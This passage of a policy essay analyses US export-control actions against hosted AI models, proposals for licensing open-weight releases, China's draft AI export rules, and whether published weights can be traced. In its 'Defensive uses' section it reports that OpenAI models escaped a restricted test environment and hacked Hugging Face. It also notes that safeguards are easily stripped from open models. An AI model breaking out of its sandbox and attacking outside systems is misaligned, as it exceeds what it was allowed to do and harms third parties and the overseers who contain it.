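BIS's earlier statements count against treating remote use of a hosted model as an export. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. BIS opinions had also let foreign data centres rent out chips to Chinese companies, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reads those opinions as covering remote use of software too, provided the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power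 over remote access. This suggests that the House thought BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

Commerce would probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. This is difficult but possible, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. The comparison applies well to foreigners inside the United States but less well to users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

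Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain items, including some tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might qualify, and the user undoubtedly receives that answer. But this argument would support controls on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any item that their answers would help someone build.

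Commerce therefore seems to have a reasonable legal case for controlling the weights and some dangerous answers, but a weak one for controlling all foreign use of a hosted model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. BIS's November rule on remote computing avoids much of this legal problem by requiring a licence for the chips in a foreign data centre instead of for the customer's access to them.

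### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

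The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. Commerce can still use its existing powers under export law, and it soon used them on Anthropic.

OpenAI was the next company to face restrictions. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it offered the model to about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default.

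OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The following week, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models, according to a copy of its article *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

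Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system. Conner, whose think tank often criticises Trump, worries that a president could secretly give political allies early access to a powerful model or hold back a disfavoured company's product. He accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. The government reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covered among the things outsiders did not know.

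OpenAI did not legally need a licence to release GPT-5.6, but Commerce could have required one the same afternoon by sending another letter. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had ways to restrict a model whose developer skipped the voluntary process, and that companies now understood this. That makes the request hard to refuse for an American company with a hosted model.

Conner's description is therefore fair for the largest American developers. The review of GPT-5.6 was quick, and the public release came only 13 days after the limited one. But an applicant for a formal licence can usually read the criteria and may be able to challenge a refusal, while a company that has "volunteered" receives no formal refusal that it could challenge. Herbert Hoover set conditions on radio licences in the 1920s without clear legal power, and they lasted until Zenith broke them and won in court.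 An AI company could similarly test Commerce's powers, but it might lose weeks of revenue while waiting for a ruling.

### Who lost access

Commerce enforced the June order very effectively. It sent one letter to Anthropic, and two models went offline within hours. It did not have to search for the company, whose address was known. Anthropic was also valued at more than $900 billion and planned to sell shares to the public, so it had far more to lose than a pirate radio operator who ignores a fine.

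The order was much less effective at separating the people it targeted from everyone else. An email address, payment card or location does not establish a user's citizenship. The order covered a French student in Ohio on a temporary visa but not the student's American flatmate, even if both used the same internet connection.

With more time, Anthropic might have been able to ask users for passports, but it would have lost some customers and had to store sensitive documents. The list of approved organisations was simpler. It suited Mythos 5, which had relatively few users, but Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

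Some people who lost access were trying to prevent cyberattacks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Rozenshtein also warned that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

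Graylin and Rosenwasser go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), arguing that such a ban bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their employers' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born people are now citizens or permanent residents.

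### Alternatives to American models

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT copyright licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Z.ai advertised it as available across borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls".

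Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. Sakana's slogan refers to export controls, but the timing of the other two releases is weak evidence for their claim. Developing a model normally takes much longer than a day or two, so Z.ai and Rio had presumably begun before Lutnick sent his letter. The shutdown may still have affected when they released their models or how they advertised them.

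Customers were also turning to Chinese models before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users may be unusually willing to switch models.

Still, the shutdown gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model they could run themselves. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever Commerce told Anthropic or OpenAI to do.

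## How could the publication of model weights be licensed?

As of December 2026, a developer in the United States can publish the weights of an AI model without government permission. The Biden administration created an export-control category for weights in January 2025 but excluded published weights, and the Trump administration deleted the category in November 2026. China has come closer to licensing open releases, and its companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

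### Weights in American export rules

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set worldwide chip quotas and added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list, under the code 4E091. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the controls excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights of any other closed model abroad.

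Commerce also exempted from the rule closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in guarding them when a better one was free to download. More closed models would therefore have become exempt with each stronger open release.

The department had also considered controlling open models, but decided that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage and calls the weight controls largely symbolic.

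Under the exemption, a company that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one partner in India could have published them to everyone in the world without one. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to develop open models. Few companies would give away a model that cost billions just to avoid applying for a licence, but the exemption might have swayed a government-backed laboratory that was undecided about publishing.

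The exemption for published information is much older than the Diffusion Rule. Under the export regulations, technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and most published material falls outside the regulations. If anyone can get a document from a library or a website, refusing to send it to a particular foreigner doesn't stop them from getting it. The exemption also keeps the Commerce Department out of most disputes about licensing speech.

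But Commerce has made exceptions. It kept published encryption source code under its rules until the developer sent the required notice. Since 2020 it has also controlled files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the main part of a gun. The department could try to add model weights to these exceptions by changing its regulations.

Instead, the rule of 19 November 2026 that restricted remote computing also removed 4E091, Morrison Foerster reports. Commerce can still send a letter to an individual company, as it did to Anthropic in June. Mayer Brown thought the Anthropic letter might be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop an American developer from publishing weights.

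### Open models under European and state laws

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to apply for permission to publish. Developers who release a model under a free and open copyright licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

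Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers could make a developer hesitate to release a model, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval.

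California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are lighter. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out. Both laws cover open and hosted models, and neither lets an official refuse a release. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could publish a powerful model and have far fewer duties than a large company that hosts a weaker one.

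### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company later accused of using banned chips in Thailand, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

American officials responded before that date. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration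 seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not account for K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people were overstating distillation's role. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and could have gained from the accusation.

On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 others signed it, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. They opposed a ban on open weights and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". OpenAI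 signed a few days later. Many signatories had a commercial interest in open weights, since anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips from a company like Nvidia and perhaps servers from one like Dell.

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. This may be why officials threatened the developer instead.

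In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. But the administration appears not to have put Moonshot on the Entity List by early December, and Americans could still lawfully download K3 then.

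The threats did not stop Moonshot from publishing either, and in November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world, but the newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and was celebrating the release.

### Proposals for controlling releases

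Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on who would have to comply, which differs among the main proposals. Only some of those proposals are licensing schemes.

| Design | Who must apply or comply | What triggers the duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer | A plan to publish a model above a set limit | A regulator, before publication |
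| Approval of training | The developer | A planned training run above a set limit or level of risk | A regulator, before training |
| Blacklisting | The developer's suppliers | The government lists the developer | Officials, case by case |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that run the model for customers | Hosting a covered foreign model | Usually a court, after harm |
| Safe harbour | Developers who choose to take part | A request for legal protection | A tester, and later a court |

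#### Approval before release

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in which an independent body would oversee companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release between open and closed. A regulator could use such tiers to, for instance, give vetted researchers the weights before everyone else.

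The limit could be based on the model's size, the computing used to train it or what it can do. Size and computing can give very different results because many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight used. Suppose a model with 2.8 trillion weights uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take roughly 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would exceed a limit of 2 trillion weights, but its training would use only about one-eleventh of the operations allowed under a limit of 10²⁶.

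Testing what a model can do comes closer to measuring what a regulator cares about. But the testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and perhaps train it further, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. CNAS warns that some judgments may be wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test would spread worldwide.

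If most models were harmless, even a fairly accurate test could lead a regulator to refuse more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of them dangerous, and the test correctly classifies 90% of each kind. On average, the regulator would refuse 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. It would also approve a dangerous model about once in every 200 applications, and could not recall the weights after publication. A stricter test would let fewer dangerous models through but would refuse more harmless ones.

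#### Approval of training

Other proposals would act earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It would also have laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

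A control on training would cover closed models as well as open ones. It would also apply while the developer still needed a large data centre, which makes the developer easier to find. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the regulator would have less evidence than at release.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Much of the bill is a prohibition rather than a licensing scheme, because no developer could apply for a licence to do what it bans.

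#### Blacklists and liability for hosts

An Entity List designation would require Moonshot's suppliers, not Moonshot itself, to apply for licences. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide whom to list. Moonshot already needs a licence to own advanced American chips, so a listing would mainly extend the licence requirement to other goods and software. A listing alone would not stop Americans from using Moonshot's models, because downloading weights sends nothing to the company. Treasury sanctions could restrict dealings with the company more broadly.

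In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Listing a developer seems a poor way to control a model that is already public, but the threat of listing might discourage the next release if the developer needs American suppliers or customers.

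Making hosts liable would have a more direct effect inside the United States, where hosting companies have offices, customers and bank accounts. These companies often earn little from a model that their competitors can also offer, so many would probably drop it to avoid an unpredictable lawsuit. Liability could therefore work almost like a ban on commercial hosting, without any official refusing an application. Customers with enough hardware could still run the model themselves.

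#### A safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from some legal liability if they meet published conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, because developers looking for a model to download increasingly start with a Chinese one. If the conditions included safety tests, a developer could still publish an untested model, but without the protection.

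Developers' interest in such a scheme would depend on how much liability they would otherwise face. If courts seldom held them responsible for what other people did with their models, the protection would be worth little and few would pay for the tests. A Chinese developer with no American assets would have even less reason to take part.

### The argument for approval before release

The main argument for approval before release is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes. When Commerce objected to Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off that night and added a better classifier before restoring it, which Moonshot could not do with K3 because K3's weights are public.

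Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded model than from a hosted one. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people could quickly strip safeguards from open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the same point but argues that the United States should respond by developing safer open models.

The danger grows as open models catch up. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It compared open models from mid-April, and Uren thought K3 was a significant advance on those. If the estimate is right, attackers will be able to download a model similar to a new closed one in less than a year, and defenders have until then to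 repair the flaws it can find.

One reply is that a regulator should count only the danger a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, recommends comparing what people can do with an open model with what they can already do using existing technology. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can get it easily. Refusing a licence for a model achieves very little if someone has already published an equally capable one.

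This reply is persuasive for models whose abilities are already freely available. It does not apply to the first model to make a dangerous ability freely available, which is the release a licensing authority would most want to stop. The authority would have to compare each model with the best open one worldwide, as Commerce did with 4E091, and might find that the most important releases were outside its jurisdiction.

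Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true for a company choosing a model for its own use, since it can inspect the model and keep its data on its own machines. But the company's security is separate from what an attacker could do with the same weights.

A release licence would also miss some of the most dangerous models. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the worst case may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. If the main concern is authoritarian governments' use of AI, as it is in that statement, it makes little difference whether a developer publishes the weights.

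### The arguments against

#### Feasibility

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of training a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a government would eventually have to monitor far more developers. They preferred to strengthen the systems that attackers might target.

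In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 1.6 × 10²⁴. That is roughly half of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, and many companies could afford it.

Events since 2023 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta published the weights of a roughly comparable model 16 months later. But a licence that delayed publication by only a year or two could still give hospitals and power companies time to prepare. Whether the delay would outweigh the drawbacks of licensing depends on whether they used the time and whether foreign developers published equivalent models anyway. Similarly, a Just Security article argues that export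 controls in general may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

#### Capture

Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Rules that apply to everyone can still favour large firms. A $5 million evaluation is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Developers that give their models away also earn nothing directly from most users, so they have less income to pay for tests. Brookings argues that regulations penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and let other countries lead in open models.

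Some evidence suggests that closed developers have sought such rules. Uren relays a report in which a source close to the Trump administration said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models. This is one anonymous source, and OpenAI publicly signed the letter opposing a ban. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). But the plan would put the heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic, and a proposal can be good even if it is self-interested.

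As with radio, it is easier to establish who would gain from a release licence than what anyone's motives are. Exempting small models and having the government pay for the tests could limit these gains. But the licence would still help companies that sell access to closed models if it kept strong free alternatives off the market.

#### Duties without licences

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, argued in his 2024 Brookings article that the useful part of a licence is its duties, which governments can impose by law without making anyone apply for one. A law could require every developer to test its models, publish the results and take reasonable care. The state laws in California and New York do some of this. Developers would not have to wait for official approval, and no official could block a product for political reasons.

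This works well when a developer can correct a mistake or pay for the harm. It works less well for weights, which the developer cannot recall. If a company with $50 million in assets published a model that helped someone cause $5 billion of damage, the victims could recover at most 1 per cent of their losses from it. The threat of paying would therefore be too weak to make the company careful enough. Compulsory insurance might help, though insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Wheeler's approach seems better than a licence for most models, and the case for requiring permission in advance is limited to the few whose release could cause harm on that scale.

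#### Defensive uses

An incident in July 2026 showed what defenders could lose if licensing restricted the publication of model weights. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of the restricted environment where the company was running them and hacked Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Hugging Face needed to show an AI model the real attack commands to investigate, but the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the analysis because their providers could not tell whether Hugging Face was a victim or an attacker.

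Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so it didn't have to send sensitive data to another company. According to Uren, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

Supporters of licensing could reply that approved defenders should get hosted models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have approval yet, and all of Mythos 5's partners lost access for two weeks in June when Commerce intervened. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 if new releases had needed a licence, since the model was already public, but not if using Chinese models had been banned. The incident is therefore a stronger argument against such a ban than against licensing new releases.

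### China's draft controls

Beijing was considering its own restrictions before K3 appeared. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussions to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks.

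China also had good reasons to keep publishing. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", while also calling for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Cheung and Wang explained that open models help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers models to design for. They expected a tiered system in which developers would publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

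On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its export control list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Companies could apply for a licence to export the 26 restricted technologies but not the 14 prohibited ones.

The most detailed explanation of the draft is *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. This affiliation makes the account a good guide to how the government wants people to understand the rules. The explanation lists criteria such as training with more than 10²⁶ operations, having more than 2 trillion weights and ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. How many models the rules cover depends heavily on whether a model has to meet one of these criteria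 or all of them.

A ranking would keep up with technical progress, unlike the fixed limits on computer speed in the 1990s. But a model's rank would depend on which tests officials use. K3 ranked in the top three on all three public rankings that Uren consulted, but a model nearer tenth place could easily be above the cutoff on one and below it on another. Its rank could also fall when a competitor released a better model.

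The draft would also prohibit exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data", its most sensitive category, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would restrict the export of AI agents above a certain level of performance and prohibit exporting those made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The draft is much milder for open releases than these categories suggest. Developers who publish AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would grant almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also would not cover access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

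China's approach here is almost the reverse of the American one. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models but did not restrict published weights. The Chinese draft would require a licence, even if an automatic one, to publish weights, and would not restrict hosted models. China's choice makes more sense as a way of keeping control, because a company can later cut off a foreign customer of its hosted service but can't recall weights it has published.

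Yuyuan Tantian also argues that testing a model for risks costs far less than training it, so governments and independent researchers can do it without being leading AI developers. Testing does take far less computing, but tests can still miss a dangerous ability, which is the problem CNAS raised.

Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the government considers comments on the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas use by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot released K3.1 Pro later. As the largest open model, it must have at least as many weights as K3, well above the 2 trillion mark, so the new system had not stopped very large releases.

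An automatic licence resembles the radio licences that Herbert Hoover had to issue to every qualified applicant before 1927. Officials learn who is publishing what but do not choose between applicants. They could start choosing later, and a Chinese company would be much less likely than Zenith was to beat the government in court. In her 2026 Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models.

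If Beijing began refusing licences, a foreign company that already has a copy of K3 could keep using it but might not get its successor. Washington has no comparable power over these releases, because the developers are in China.

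## What can a licence control once weights are public?

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but a government could still require a licence to store, adapt or run the model. Whether it could enforce that requirement depends largely on the model's size. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 need a company with a server room to run it for them. A model about a hundredth of that size runs on a single graphics card, so someone can use it at home without anyone else knowing.

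### From the first download to private use

Many people get open weights from Hugging Face, which can record the accounts and internet addresses that download a file. An authority could in principle use those records to find out who has a copy, but only for a short time, because anyone who downloads the file can pass it on, and Hugging Face has no record of those copies.

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network, where everyone who downloads a file can also supply it to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights stayed in circulation.

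Exact copies of the weights on other websites, known as mirrors, are fairly easy to find. Software can reduce any file to a short code called a hash, and identical files have identical hashes, so a regulator could give websites a list of hashes to block. It could also fine a website that refused, if the operator had a known address in a country whose courts would cooperate.

Compression makes copies harder to recognise. Users often round each weight to 4 bits to save memory. The resulting file has a different hash, although the model behaves much as before. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral, and within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the leaked version. A developer can trace a leak if each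 customer's copy carries a different mark, but everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a mark cannot show which of them passed it on.

Regulators must decide who is responsible for a model that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. American radio rules put the responsibility on anyone who modifies a certified device without the certificate holder's permission. Under the European Commission's more lenient 2025 guidelines on AI, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

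That threshold suits a company that largely rebuilds a model, but misses a person who strips out its safeguards. For a model that uses 50 billion weights per token and took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Several other parties could have prevented a given harm. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* points out that the developer controls training and the decision to release, the repository controls security checks and access, and whoever builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach. A law could give each of them duties that match what they control, but it would still be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who fine-tunes a model and posts the result.

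People may also rename a model, though outsiders have sometimes noticed. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user spotted Kimi's name in a model identifier, and Cursor confirmed that it had used the model. Moonshot said the use was authorised. The same month, users reported that a configuration file in Rakuten AI 3.0, a model from the Japanese company Rakuten, listed the model's design as DeepSeek V3.

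Both discoveries depended on a name that the developer left in a public product. An investigator who has both sets of weights can also compare them, since fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. But a company that hosts a renamed model doesn't have to show anyone the weights.

Private use is the hardest to detect, because the authorities would normally learn of it only after it caused harm or after they seized the computer for another reason. Governments can still make possession a crime. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to do this for AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Such a law gives prosecutors another charge against people the police have already caught, but it doesn't help the police find offenders.

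### Do labels stay with a model?

A release licence could require every copy of a model to carry a label naming the original and the conditions of its use. The MIT copyright licence and others like it already require anyone who redistributes a model released under them to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Compliance with these copyright licences gives some idea of whether people would keep the label.

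Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models whose pages named one of three such copyright licences. The required text was missing from 95.8 per cent of them, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used models with both, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice.

The applications did much better at including their own licence documents. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 74.2 per cent had both the licence text and a notice. The missing text is therefore probably due more to carelessness than to deliberate evasion. Hugging Face lets developers label a model "MIT" without adding the licence text. Compliance would presumably rise if the site refused such uploads.

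The researchers could still link models to applications when paperwork was missing, because programmers usually load a model by its full name. Tracing models back to their training data was harder. Of 152,246 models that had at least one "like" or were ancestors of one that did, Jewitt and colleagues could link 39,942 (about 26 per cent) to a dataset. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a related study, reports that only 7.1 per cent of all models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

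These links rely on what developers choose to declare. The FCC had a similar problem with CB radio, where the rules required call signs but many users gave nicknames instead. Labels would help a regulator follow companies that want to comply, but would reveal little about anyone with a reason to remove them.

### Size as the dividing line

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For Kimi K3 at 4 bits, that is 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.4 terabytes.

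| Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | AI chips needed (80 GB each) | Gaming cards needed (32 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 3 | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 44 |

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but the selection keeps changing, so the computer must be able to read any of them quickly.

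Newer AI chips have more memory, and a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips would have just enough to hold K3's weights. It would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and draw more than ten kilowatts, enough for several homes. Few individuals would buy one, but a university or a well-funded criminal group could. The server would also fall far below the November rule's limit on remote computing, a combined TPP of 12 million. Eight Nvidia B200s have a combined TPP of about 288,000, so a customer could rent enough chips for 41 copies of K3 before reaching the limit.

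Running a model takes more memory than storing its weights, because the computer must also store data about the text it is processing. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for this and 2 for other software. That leaves room for a model with about 27 billion weights on an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, and about 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32. Epoch AI gave the RTX 5090's price as under $2,500. A model with 30 billion weights therefore fits comfortably on the newer card, but fits on the older one only if the text is shorter.

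Owners can work around the limits by keeping some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or rounding them further, but the model then usually runs much more slowly or gives worse answers.

Small models are also improving. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. Across four measures, the small models' average lag ranged from 6.3 to 12.4 months, and was longest on a measure based on which answers users preferred. The data run only to August 2025. The lag in everyday use could be longer, because developers may train small models to do well on particular tests.

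Large open models catch up sooner. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Suppose both lags hold, and a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January. Large open models would have it in May, and models for home graphics cards between July and the following January. For the two to eight months after May, people who wanted the ability without a closed provider's safeguards would need a server or a host. The estimate is rough because the lags come from different years and different tests, but it suggests that controls on hosts would lose much of their value within a year.

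### Who can still be regulated

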